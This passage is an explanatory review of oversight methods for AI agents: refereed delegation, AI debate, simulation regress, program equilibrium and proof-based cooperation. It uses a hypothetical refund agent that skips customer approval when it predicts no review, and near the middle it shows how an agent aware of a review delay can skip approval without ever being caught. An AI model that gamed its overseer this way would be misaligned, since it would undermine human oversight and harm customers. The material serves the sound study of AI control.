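The client does less computation because both companies run the whole program, which at least doubles the total computation. The companies must also be real rivals, because if they agree on a false result, there is no dispute and the client never checks anything.

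Two honest companies must also get exactly the same states. This is hard with neural networks because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. In 2025 Arasu Arun and colleagues built Verde, a system for settling disputes about running and training neural networks. It includes software that fixes the order of the arithmetic so that honest results match to the last digit. For an agent's run, the companies would also have to use the same random draws and the same replies from customers and tools.

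Refereed delegation can then settle whether a given policy produced a given transcript, but it can settle whether opening a particular order was a mistake only if the overseer has a rule that decides this from a single step. With such a rule and a full transcript, halving is unnecessary, because a rival who thinks the agent broke the rule can name the turn, and the overseer has to check only that one.

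### Debates between AI models

Many disputes concern arguments rather than computations. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI models debate a question in front of a human judge who couldn't answer it alone. The models compete to win, and the three researchers hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending one.

Debate saves the judge effort in much the same way as halving. Suppose a conclusion rests on ten claims, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. The argument then contains a million basic claims. One debater challenges a claim at the top level, the other defends it with ten claims from the next level, and the first challenges one of those. After six challenges they reach a basic claim, which the judge can check directly.

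Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe what debate could achieve. With two perfect debaters, a judge limited to short computations could decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. If the judge instead read a single written proof, it could decide only problems in NP, which most theorists believe is a much smaller class.

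"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 88.9% of the time when two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns choosing the pixels, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with language models by having judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read and quote. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that debate helped less consistently when the judge could see everything the debaters could. An overseer with a full transcript is in this second situation, though a very long transcript may be almost as hard to use as one it can't see.

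Perfect debaters can always find the false claim in a bad argument, but real ones may not. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described arguments so long and tangled that neither debater knows which step is wrong. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false, but if it challenges one of 1,000 plausible steps at random, it has a 0.1% chance of picking the one that fails. If it can't point to an error, the judge may side with the other debater.

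Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in 2025 called prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only assigns each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover must then pick a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. An honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

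The guarantee requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. Long chains of reasoning often aren't stable. If a conclusion requires 1,000 independent steps to all be correct, lowering each step's probability from 100% to 99.9% lowers the conclusion's probability to 37%.

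## How can an overseer and a policy that model each other avoid an endless regress?

A simulation regress can arise when an agent chooses its actions based on what it expects its overseer to do. To simulate such an agent, the overseer has to simulate the agent's prediction of the overseer. That prediction may include the overseer's simulation of the agent, and so on without end.

The prisoner's dilemma gives a simple case. Suppose each player submits a program with two steps:

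1. Run the other program, with this program as its opponent.
2. If the other program cooperates, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

This works against a program that always cooperates or always defects, but it never finishes against a copy of itself. A runs B, which runs A, and so on, so none of them reaches step two.

More computing power wouldn't help, because the code doesn't determine an answer. Each program has copied the other correctly whether both cooperate or both defect.

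In other cases, no definite answer is consistent. Suppose the refund agent asks for the customer's approval only if it expects the overseer to review the run, and the overseer reviews the run only if it expects the agent not to ask. If the overseer is going to review, the agent asks. But then the overseer has no reason to review, so the agent doesn't ask, which gives the overseer a reason to review after all.

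A player can limit how deep the simulation goes, stop it at random, or look for a set of predictions that are consistent with each other.

### Limiting the depth

A depth limit fixes a bottom level. A level-0 player doesn't model the other player. A level-1 player assumes it faces a level-0 player, a level-2 player assumes it faces a level-1 player, and so on. Economists call this level-*k* reasoning.

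In the review example, suppose a level-0 overseer never reviews, so a level-1 agent skips asking for approval. A level-2 overseer expects this and reviews, so a level-3 agent asks for approval, and a level-4 overseer doesn't review. Adding levels never settles whether to review. The level-4 overseer is right about a level-3 agent, but it would let a level-1 agent skip approval, so it needs to know how deeply the agent reasons.

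Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, worked out this approach for agents that act over many turns with incomplete information. In a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), a standard planning model for a single agent, the agent assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world, updates them after each observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Their interactive POMDP adds the other agent to the state of the world, so the planner also assigns probabilities to what the other agent wants and believes, and works out how that agent's beliefs change with what it probably observed.

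One example is a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, -100 for opening the tiger's door, and -1 for listening. A listener hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. With one turn left, opening a door is better than listening only if the player is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. Two growls from the same side make a lone player 97% sure.

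With a second player, the tiger is again placed behind a random door whenever either player opens one, so earlier growls become worthless. A level-0 player treats the other player as noise. If it assumes that each door opens with probability 0.1 on any turn, two matching growls make it only 95% sure where the tiger is. A level-1 player models the other player, so it can predict when a door is likely to open, as well as how often. It can work out that the other player will be at most 85% sure after one growl and will therefore listen again. No door will open between the two growls, so the level-1 player can be 97% sure after two that match.

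The computation required rises steeply with depth. If the planner considers up to *M* models of the other agent at each level, a level-*l* plan requires solving on the order of *M*ˡ single-agent problems. With ten models per level, that is about ten problems at level one, a hundred at level two and a thousand at level three. Each problem is at least as hard as any in PSPACE when the number of turns is fixed, and with no limit on turns, no program can solve every case. Without a bottom level, a planner can only approach the right answer by computing for longer and longer.

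Stronger assumptions reduce the computation needed for deeper levels of modeling. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) predicts the other agent's behavior by assuming that agent can see the full state of the world. The planner then doesn't have to track the other agent's beliefs about the state, and prediction time grows only in proportion to the depth and the number of turns. The prediction can be wrong if the other agent's view is poor, but the paper proves that the plan's guarantee improves as this error shrinks.

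No fixed depth protects against an agent that reasons more deeply. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that a player that reasons only to a fixed level may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

### How much depth is worth

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, 2013) measured the value of depth by having simulated players compete in four games. Three were versions of rock-paper-scissors, two with five actions instead of three. The fourth was Limited Bidding, in which each player has tokens worth one to five, uses each token once, and wins a round by playing the higher one. In all four games, a player that chooses at random scores zero on average whatever its opponent does, and a player can score more only by predicting its opponent.

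Suppose both players have mostly played paper. A zero-order player expects its opponent to play paper again, so it plays scissors. A first-order player looks at its own record, expects the opponent to counter paper with scissors, and plays rock. A second-order player looks at the opponent's record, reasons that the opponent expects scissors and will play rock, and plays paper.

Players don't know how deeply their opponents reason, so they keep the simpler predictions too. A second-order player has three predictions and weights them by its confidence in each. In one example, a first-order player's record of its opponent's past moves suggests a 50% chance of rock, 30% of paper and 20% of scissors. On that basis alone it would play paper. But it thinks the opponent expects it to play rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.5 and scissors with 0.1. The opponent's best reply is then paper. With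 90% confidence in this reasoning, the player puts the chance of paper at 93% (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3), so it switches to scissors.

De Weerd and colleagues found that first-order and second-order players clearly beat opponents that reasoned less deeply in all four games. A third order added little, and in Limited Bidding, third-order players scored close to zero against second-order ones. These results are unlikely to be due to chance, since each graph summarises 6.5 million simulated games.

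In *Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij found that third-order players had only a marginal advantage over second-order ones, even when the game had more than three actions. They added actions to test whether deeper reasoning was useless only because, with three actions, a few steps of reasoning lead back to the starting point.

How deeply people reason about an opponent depends on the opponent. In *Negotiating with other minds*, Verbrugge, Verheij and de Weerd (2017) found that second-order reasoning greatly helped simulated negotiators, and that people used it when their partner did. Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge had people play the Mod game, a relative of rock-paper-scissors with many more actions, against programs of known depth. People who knew they faced a second-order or third-order program reasoned up to the fourth order and scored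 higher as a result, whereas earlier experiments with other games had found only shallow reasoning.

However, depth is hard to infer from behaviour. Verbrugge, de Weerd and Diepgrond (2018), in *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents*, analysed children and adults playing a simple guessing game. Many appeared to model their opponent, but the analysis often classed players as merely reacting to the previous round. An overseer estimating an agent's depth from a few dozen actions could make the same kind of mistake.

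Tests of language models have mostly measured whether the models can follow nested beliefs, not whether they use them against an opponent. In 2023 Yinghui He and colleagues found that models' accuracy dropped as questions about a story went from simple beliefs to fourth-order ones. In 2024 Winnie Street and colleagues reported that GPT-4 matched adults overall on nested-belief questions and did better than them at the sixth order. Both studies used older models, so an overseer can't safely assume that a current agent stops at two levels.

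### Stopping at random

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) ends the regress without a preset limit on its depth. With some small probability *e*, his program cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action.

When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one of them happens to cooperate outright. Each program above it then copies that move, up to the two real programs, so they always cooperate. The chance of exactly *k* nested simulations is (1 − *e*)ᵏ*e*, and the average number is (1 − *e*)/*e*. With *e* = 0.05, the average is 19, and the chance of 60 or more is about 5%.

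A smaller *e* costs more computation, while a larger one gives more away to programs that always defect.

| *e* | Average number of nested simulations | Chance of cooperating with a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1% |

Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, as long as *e* is at most one-half. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and a player who defects gains 1 but reduces the other's payoff by 2. A program that defects with probability *q* therefore gains *q* on average from its own defections. The other program copies a defection with probability (1 − *e*)*q*, which reduces the first player's payoff by 2(1 − *e*)*q* on average. With *e* = 0.05, that loss is 1.9*q*, so a program that always defects gets 1.10 instead of 2.

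Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. His construction turns any strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move into a program for a game played once. The resulting program only needs to run the opponent's program, so it works even if that program is a neural network that nobody can interpret.

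The programs waste much of their computation by calling each other until one stops. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Oesterheld suggests that a compiler could recognise this pattern, draw the number of levels of calls at random, and work out the answer without running them. A program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate avoids these repeated calls, and Oesterheld has found that it also cooperates with his own program.

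A single simulation shows the other program's action but not whether that action depends on what the simulating program does, which an overseer may want to know. Oesterheld's program therefore cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could defect without changing the other's action. To find out whether an agent asks for the customer's approval because of the overseer, the overseer would have to simulate the agent both with and without the threat of a review. If the agent is also simulating the overseer, the second simulation brings back the regress.

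### When one simulation isn't enough

Suppose there are three players, and each program stops with probability *e* and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each program then starts 2(1 − *e*) new simulations on average, or 1.9 if *e* = 0.05. At that rate the average number of simulations grows with each level, from 1.9 at the first to 3.6 at the second and about 613 at the tenth.

Let *h* be the chance that the whole process ends. Either the program stops at once, or both of its simulations have to end, so

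*h* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*h*²

The two solutions are *h* = 1 and *h* = *e*/(1 − *e*). Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) prove in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that when *e* is below one-half, the chance of ending is at most the smaller solution, *e*/(1 − *e*). For *e* = 0.05, this limit is about 5%.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes that with *n* opponents, the average number of new simulations is *n*(1 − *e*). The process is certain to end only if this average is at most 1. With ten opponents, *e* would have to be at least 0.9, so the program would rarely simulate anyone.

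Simulating one opponent chosen at random is sometimes enough. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which this works if *e* is at most one-third, because a player who defects punishes everyone else at once. Simulating one opponent fails when the punishment has to target the player who defected first. In another of their games, players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 or keep 8 for themselves, and player 1 can only take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 1 can't tell whom to punish, because player 2 may have defected first or may be punishing a defection by player 3 in a simulation one level down.

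#### Making the simulations stop together

The fix by Cooper and colleagues gives all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program's time step is the count of numbers before the first one below *e*. If the count is zero, the program acts at once. Otherwise, it runs every program, including itself, on shortened copies of the list.

Suppose *e* = 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Three numbers come before 0.02, so each real program runs three imaginary rounds before it acts.

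| Round | List the programs receive | What they can take into account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02, … | Nothing |
| 2 | 0.88, 0.02, … | Round 1 |
| 3 | 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, … | Rounds 1 and 2 |
| Real game | 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, … | Rounds 1 to 3 |

Every simulation has a shorter list than the program that started it, so all of them end. A simulated program has access only to its own list and can't determine whether any program is running it from a later step. It is like a player in a repeated game that ends with probability *e* after each round, who never knows which round is the last. This helps an overseer, because an agent that can't distinguish the simulations from the real run can't behave well only in the simulations.

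The programs can also do more than copy one action, because they see every player's full history and can tell who defected first.

If programs don't store their results, round 3 has to rerun rounds 1 and 2, and round 2 has to rerun round 1. With three players at time step 19, this comes to about 275 billion program runs, of which only 57 are different. The process always ends, but its average running time is infinite when *e* is small. If each program stores and reuses every result, the average is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/*e*, as long as the programs' own decision rules are quick to compute.

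#### What shared randomness makes possible

Cooper and colleagues prove that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable set of average payoffs in which every player gets more than their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most they can secure when all the others choose their strategies to keep it as low as possible. Results like this about repeated games are usually called folk theorems.

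For example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If anyone defects, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. If nobody defects and only one pirate hires a lawyer, that pirate gets 9 and the others still get 10. But if two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9, whatever the third does. Any two pirates can therefore limit the third to 9, and the theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which all three cooperate.

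The theorem covers bad outcomes as well as good ones. An outcome can be an equilibrium even if a player gets only slightly more than the others could force on them. Oesterheld says in his interview with Filan that he has mixed feelings about the theorem for this reason.

The players also have to agree on many details beforehand, including the source of random numbers and the value of *e*. If their values of *e* differ slightly, the programs still end, but their behaviour no longer matches a repeated game. The programs in the proof also punish any player whose action depends on private random numbers, because a simulation can't show which numbers that player will draw in the real game. An overseer and an agent from different companies might not agree on any of these details, and an agent that intends to misbehave has little reason to agree to them.

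### Without shared randomness

Without a shared list, each program can use a private one and pass it to its simulations. The simulations still end, but what happens in them is unrelated to what the other programs actually do, and two programs may simulate quite different histories.

The pirates can then no longer sustain full cooperation. Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, and his program decides this by a number further down the list than any simulation reaches. In pirate 2's simulations, that number is the same in every round, so pirate 2 sees pirate 1 defect either always or never. Pirates 2 and 3 therefore each notice with probability 3/4, independently. The lawyer needs two clients, but both pirates notice only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 gets 10.75 on average if they respond by hiring a lawyer and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting, both more than the 10 he would get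 by cooperating.

A cleverer simulation doesn't solve this problem. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, the pirates cannot fully cooperate if their programs use each other's code only by running it and never fail to halt as a punishment. The proof treats the depth of a program's simulations as its time step. If a pirate defects only at depth *t* or more, another pirate can notice only at depth *t* + 1 or more.

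Suppose pirate 1 defects whenever she reaches depth *t*, the largest depth she reaches with probability at least 3/4. To deter her, pirate 2 must reach depth *t* + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could also defect at that depth, so pirate 1 must reach depth *t* + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of *t* as the largest such depth.

For payoffs that don't depend on coordinated chance, the folk theorem holds without shared randomness if each player's action adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff. In the game where player 1 moves 3 from one player to another, a defector gains 5 by defecting but loses 6 if both others notice. Each of them notices at least a share 1 − *e* of defections, so defecting leads to a net loss on average if *e* is below 1/6.

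The regress also disappears if only one side simulates. In a trust game that Cooper and colleagues describe, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. Player 2 can earn more by occasionally keeping everything. If its program does so at random 25% of the time, player 2 receives the money 75% of the time and keeps an average of $3 when it does, for an expected $2.25, compared with $2 if it always returned $4.

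If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, player 2 would earn only about $1.69 with the same level of greed, and no more than $2 at any level. Player 1 can run as many simulations as the budget allows because player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone. Likewise, when an agent acts without simulating its overseer, the overseer can use ordinary rollouts and doesn't need a way to end a regress.

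### Predictions that agree with each other

Two players could look for probabilities that make both of their predictions correct, instead of simulating each other. In the review example, suppose the agent gains 1 by skipping the yes if nobody reviews the run and loses 3 if somebody does. The overseer loses 1 whenever it reviews a run and 5 whenever it fails to review a skip. If the overseer reviews a quarter of runs, the agent gains as much as it loses from skipping, on average. If the agent skips the yes in a fifth of runs, the overseer loses as much on average by reviewing as by not reviewing. These two probabilities form a Nash equilibrium. They are consistent with each other, although no definite pair of actions was.

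*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) extends this idea to programs in general. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the same oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether another program will give a certain output with a probability above some threshold. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above the threshold and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

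The random answers avoid the diagonal argument against perfect predictors. Suppose the contrary refund agent asks the oracle whether the agent will pay with probability above one-half, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the agent pays half the time. That probability equals the threshold, so the oracle may answer at random.

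The agent and the overseer in the review example can use the oracle in the same way. The agent asks whether the chance of a review is above 1/4, and the overseer asks whether the chance of a skip is above 1/5. The oracle can answer yes to the agent 80% of the time and yes to the overseer 25% of the time. The agent then skips in 20% of runs and the overseer reviews in 25%, so both probabilities are exactly at their thresholds. Fallenstein and colleagues describe the result as a foundation for classical game theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world rather than a special category.

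Consistency alone doesn't choose between good and bad outcomes. If two programs each cooperate with the same probability *p* as the other, every value of *p* is consistent. Adding Oesterheld's small chance of cooperating outright gives

*p* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*

and the only solution is *p* = 1. The random stop therefore does more than end the simulation. It also removes the outcome in which both programs defect.

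### Learning about an opponent that is also learning

A reflective oracle lets players predict programs they already know, but a player that doesn't know its opponent's policy has to learn it from the opponent's actions. A Bayesian player starts with a set of possible policies, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities after every turn. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if each player initially gives its opponent's actual policy positive probability, a condition they called a grain of truth, the players' predictions become accurate and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

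The grain-of-truth problem is the difficulty of finding a set of policies that meets this condition for both players. Suppose an overseer considers every policy that a computer can run in a thousand steps per turn. To find its best response, it has to weigh all of those policies against each other, which takes far more than a thousand steps, so its own policy is outside the set. If the agent considers the same set, it gives the overseer's actual policy zero probability. Enlarging the set makes the best response harder to compute, so the overseer's policy is outside the larger set too.

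Reflective oracles offer a way to avoid the regress, because programs that consult one can compute best responses to other programs that consult it, and those responses belong to the same set of programs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs a set of policies that meets Kalai and Lehrer's requirements. Over time, the players settle close to an equilibrium, but before then they can exploit each other's habits. For example, if an opponent in rock-paper-scissors has usually played rock, a Bayesian player may respond with paper instead of choosing at random.

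Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further by having each agent predict its own actions as well as everything else. Each hypothesis describes a whole "universe" that contains the agent and everyone it deals with. The idealised agent considers every universe that a computer program can generate and gives shorter programs more weight. With a reflective oracle, its hypotheses include the true universe, and such agents come to predict each other correctly. The paper calls this infinite-order theory of mind because it covers every level of "I predict that you predict".

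An agent that predicts its own behavior also acts differently. A universe with two similar agents takes a shorter program to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the agent starts out expecting other agents to be somewhat like it. It treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose, so two copies can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without reading or running each other's code. The same reasoning might help an overseer built on the same language model as the agent it watches, since what the overseer would do is evidence of what the agent will do.

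A bounded overseer can't run any of these constructions. No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers directly. For some reflective oracles, a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody can tell when they have settled. For others, no program can do even this. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* calls a real-world counterpart "at least distantly plausible" because oracles of the first kind exist, but says the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. The guarantees for learning also cover only what happens eventually, so they give no assurance within the ten turns a refund takes.

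A bounded overseer can still compute consistent probabilities in a small game, as in the review example, if it knows the agent's payoffs. If the agent gains 3 instead of 1 from a missed review, the overseer has to review half of all runs instead of a quarter to remove the temptation to skip. Meulemans and colleagues point out that current language models, like the idealised agents, learn to predict actions and observations together. The theory may therefore be a guide to how such models reason about each other, but learning this way doesn't give them the grain of truth on which the theory's guarantees depend.

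## What does computing one turn at a time add?

Two programs that simulate each other may never finish, but two players in a repeated game can keep consulting each other's moves if each looks only at turns that have already happened. Every lookup goes to an earlier turn, so the chain of lookups ends without any need to stop simulations at random. Programmers have used the same idea, called lazy evaluation, since the 1970s.

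### Lazy evaluation

Most programming languages compute a function's inputs before they run the function. A lazy language computes a value only when the program needs it, then stores it for reuse. Two 1976 papers made the idea influential.

*A Lazy Evaluator*, by Henderson and Morris, begins with a function of two inputs, *x* and *y*, that returns 1 if *x* is 0 and *y* × *y* otherwise. If *y* takes an hour to compute, a language that computes all inputs first wastes that hour when *x* is 0, and a language that recomputes *y* wherever it appears takes two hours when *x* is not 0. A lazy language computes *y* only when *x* is not 0, and then only once.

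Friedman and Wise (1976), in *CONS should not Evaluate its Arguments*, changed how the language Lisp builds lists. In their version, adding an item to a list stores only a "suspension", a record of how to compute the item, and the computation waits until another operation looks at it. A program can then define an endless list, such as the whole numbers from *i* upwards:

integers(*i*) = *i*, followed by integers(*i* + 1)

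An ordinary language would try to build the whole list and never finish. A lazy language asked for the second item of integers(0) takes three steps:

1. It opens integers(0) and finds 0, followed by a suspended integers(0 + 1).
2. It skips the 0 and opens integers(0 + 1), which starts with a suspended 0 + 1.
3. It computes 0 + 1 and returns 1.

This works because the program can reach any item by computing only what comes before it. If an item's definition required the item itself, even a program in a lazy language would run forever.

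An overseer can treat a simulated run as a lazy list of turns and stop as soon as the agent breaks a safety property, without computing the later turns. Henderson and Morris describe a program that compares two large structures and stops at the first difference. In the same way, an overseer could simulate the old and new versions of an agent on the same refund and stop at the first turn where they act differently.

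Lazy evaluation can't skip the middle of a run, though. Turn ten depends on the nine turns before it, so the program has to compute all of them to produce the final database entry. An overseer that wants only the outcome saves no computation this way and still needs another shortcut.

### Players who consult each other's earlier moves

Bird and Wadler, in *Introduction to Functional Programming*, apply lazy lists to repeated rock-paper-scissors. Each player's strategy takes the endless list of the opponent's moves and produces an endless list of replies. If *f* and *g* are the two strategies, then

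A's moves = *f*(B's moves)
B's moves = *g*(A's moves)

A lazy language can compute these definitions, even though they look circular, if both players use a strategy such as "play paper first, then copy the opponent's last move". The first move requires no information, and each later move depends only on the opponent's previous move.

The game never starts if both players wait to read the other's whole run before choosing a first move. Even one such player can be enough to prevent it from starting. If A waits for B's whole run and B copies A's last move, then B's second move depends on A's first move, which depends on B's second.

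An overseer could make the same mistake by simulating a refund to the end before announcing at turn one whether it will review the run. If the agent's behaviour at turn eight depends on the announcement, the simulation can't compute that turn without knowing what the announcement will be. The overseer could instead decide whether to review at turn eight, using the first seven turns. It could also simulate the run twice, once for each possible announcement.

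#### The cost of not storing moves

Storing each move once it is computed greatly reduces the number of calls. Suppose each player's move depends on all of the opponent's earlier moves, and the program recomputes those moves every time. A player's first move takes one call. The second takes two, one for the move itself and one for the opponent's first move. The third takes four, one for the move itself, one for the opponent's first move and two for the opponent's second. The number doubles with each further turn. The table shows how many calls one player's twentieth move takes when the program stores nothing.

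| What each move depends on | Calls for turn 20 |
|---|---|
| The opponent's last move | 20 |
| The opponent's last two moves | 17,710 |
| All of the opponent's earlier moves | 2¹⁹ = 524,288 |

If the program stores every move, it computes 40 moves for the twenty-turn game, 20 for each player. At one cent per call, the game costs 40 cents, whereas the twentieth move alone would cost more than $5,000 without storage.

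The players may still have to reread the stored moves. Bird and Wadler point out that if players reread the whole history for every move, the work for *N* rounds grows in proportion to *N*². One of their strategies bases each move on how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. With three running totals, each new move takes the same small amount of work, so the total work grows only in proportion to *N*.

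Storing turns also keeps the run consistent when policies are random. A language model that samples its words may act differently when an overseer reruns turn four. If the overseer recomputed turn four separately for turns eight and nine, those turns could follow from different histories.

Even if each action depends only on earlier turns, a regress can still arise when the players plan ahead. An agent might choose its action at turn five by simulating the overseer's response at turn six, while the overseer chooses that response by simulating what the agent will do at turn seven. A fixed last turn ends the chain, but the number of possible futures grows quickly with the number of turns. If both sides act every turn and have two options each, ten turns allow 4¹⁰ histories, or about a million.

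### Moves that depend on each other in the same turn

Lazy lists also allow a player to cheat. Bird and Wadler define a strategy that reads the opponent's move for the current round and plays whatever beats it. This strategy wins every round against the copying strategy. The copier opens with paper, so the cheat plays scissors, and when the copier then plays scissors, the cheat plays rock. The lazy program can compute these moves because the copier's move never depends on the cheat's current move.

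Two cheats can't play each other, because each needs the other's move first. Bird and Wadler prevent cheating with a wrapper that withholds the opponent's move for a round until the player has produced its own. An honest strategy plays as before, but a cheat never produces a first move, so the game stops.

Engineers who couple simulators call this circularity an algebraic loop. Gomes and colleagues define it as a variable that indirectly depends on itself, and warn that ignoring it can make simulation errors prohibitively large. An engineer coupling black-box simulators needs to know whether each one's output depends directly on its current input. An overseer could test whether an agent's output depends directly on a review by simulating the same turn with and without the review.

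#### Repeating the step until the answers agree

One remedy is fixed-point iteration. The program guesses one value, computes a second from it, uses the second value to correct the guess, and repeats until the values stop changing. Gomes and colleagues report that repeating whole simulation steps this way tends to be the most accurate method and the slowest. Some engineers compromise by making a fixed number of corrections.

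Suppose an agent sometimes enters a return without asking for approval, and an overseer sets its review rate equal to how often it expects this to happen. The agent's rate of skipping approval is 40% minus half the review rate. If the overseer starts with no reviews and uses each prediction as the next review rate, the predicted skip rate goes from 40% to 20%, 30% and 25%, and settles at about 27%.

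Iteration can fail to find a consistent answer even when one exists. Suppose the agent instead skips the question at a rate of 100% minus twice the review rate. Skip and review rates of one-third are then consistent, but an iteration that starts from no reviews alternates between reviewing every run and reviewing none, as level-*k* reasoning did.

Several answers can be consistent, as when two players copy each other's current move. The result then depends on the starting guess, so an overseer using this method would need to try more than one guess. It would also need to return the agent to the same point each time, which is easy with a simulated customer but usually impossible with a real one.

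#### Using the previous move

A delay removes the loop by making each side respond to the other's previous move. Suppose the agent asks for approval only if the overseer reviewed the previous run, and the overseer reviews only if the agent did not ask in the previous run. Their behaviour repeats every four runs.

| Run | Overseer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doesn't review | Asks |
| 2 | Doesn't review | Skips |
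| 3 | Reviews | Skips |
| 4 | Reviews | Asks |

The overseer misses one of the two skips and wastes one of its two reviews. If it loses 1 for each review and 5 for each missed skip, as in the earlier review example, it loses an average of 1.75 per run. In that example's equilibrium, where the overseer reviews a quarter of runs at random, it loses an average of 1 per run.

An agent that knows about the delay can do more damage. It skips the question when no review is due, asks it in the next run, which the overseer reviews, and then skips it again. The overseer never catches it and loses 3 per run. A delay works well for simulators of physical systems when the inputs change little between steps, but an agent can change its behaviour completely from one turn to the next.

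#### Letting one side go first

Gomes and colleagues also describe running the simulators in a fixed order, so that the second receives the first's new output instead of its old one. This can be more accurate than having both use old values, but the simulators can no longer run at the same time.

For the refund agent, this means an approval step. The agent proposes to enter the return, and the overseer decides whether to allow it before the database changes. The agent may still anticipate the decision, but that creates no loop if the decision depends only on the proposed action and the history, because the agent can then work out the overseer's reply to each possible proposal one by one. But the agent has to wait for the overseer at every such step.

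### Using proof instead of simulation

An approval step isn't possible when each side has to choose without seeing the other's move, as in the prisoner's dilemma. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that handle this case by proving facts about each other's code.

One of their programs, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proof must be in Peano Arithmetic, a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. If everything Peano Arithmetic proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

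When FairBot plays another FairBot, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev proved that they cooperate. The two programs can be written in different programming languages, whereas CliqueBots cooperate only if their code is identical.

#### Working out the moves level by level

Logicians write □P for "there is a proof of P". Provability logic studies how □ behaves, and it lets us work out FairBot's move one level at a time. The only rule we need is that □P is true at a level if P is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no levels below it, so □P is true there whatever P is. A program's real move is the one it settles on at high levels.

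FairBot cooperates at a level exactly when "□(the opponent cooperates)" is true there. Against another FairBot, the calculation goes as follows:

- At level 0, both cooperate, because every □ statement is true.
- At level 1, each cooperates because the other cooperated at level 0.
- At every higher level, each cooperates because the other did so at all the levels below.

DefectBot always defects. FairBot cooperates with it at level 0, for the same reason as before. At level 1, FairBot defects because DefectBot defected at level 0. FairBot keeps defecting at every later level because level 0 is below those levels too.

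The table adds three match-ups. RaifBot and ContrarianBot come from *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*. RaifBot defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and ContrarianBot defects only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, a more selective version of FairBot. Each row gives the moves of the program named first.

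| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| RaifBot against RaifBot | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| ContrarianBot against ContrarianBot | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot against a program that always cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

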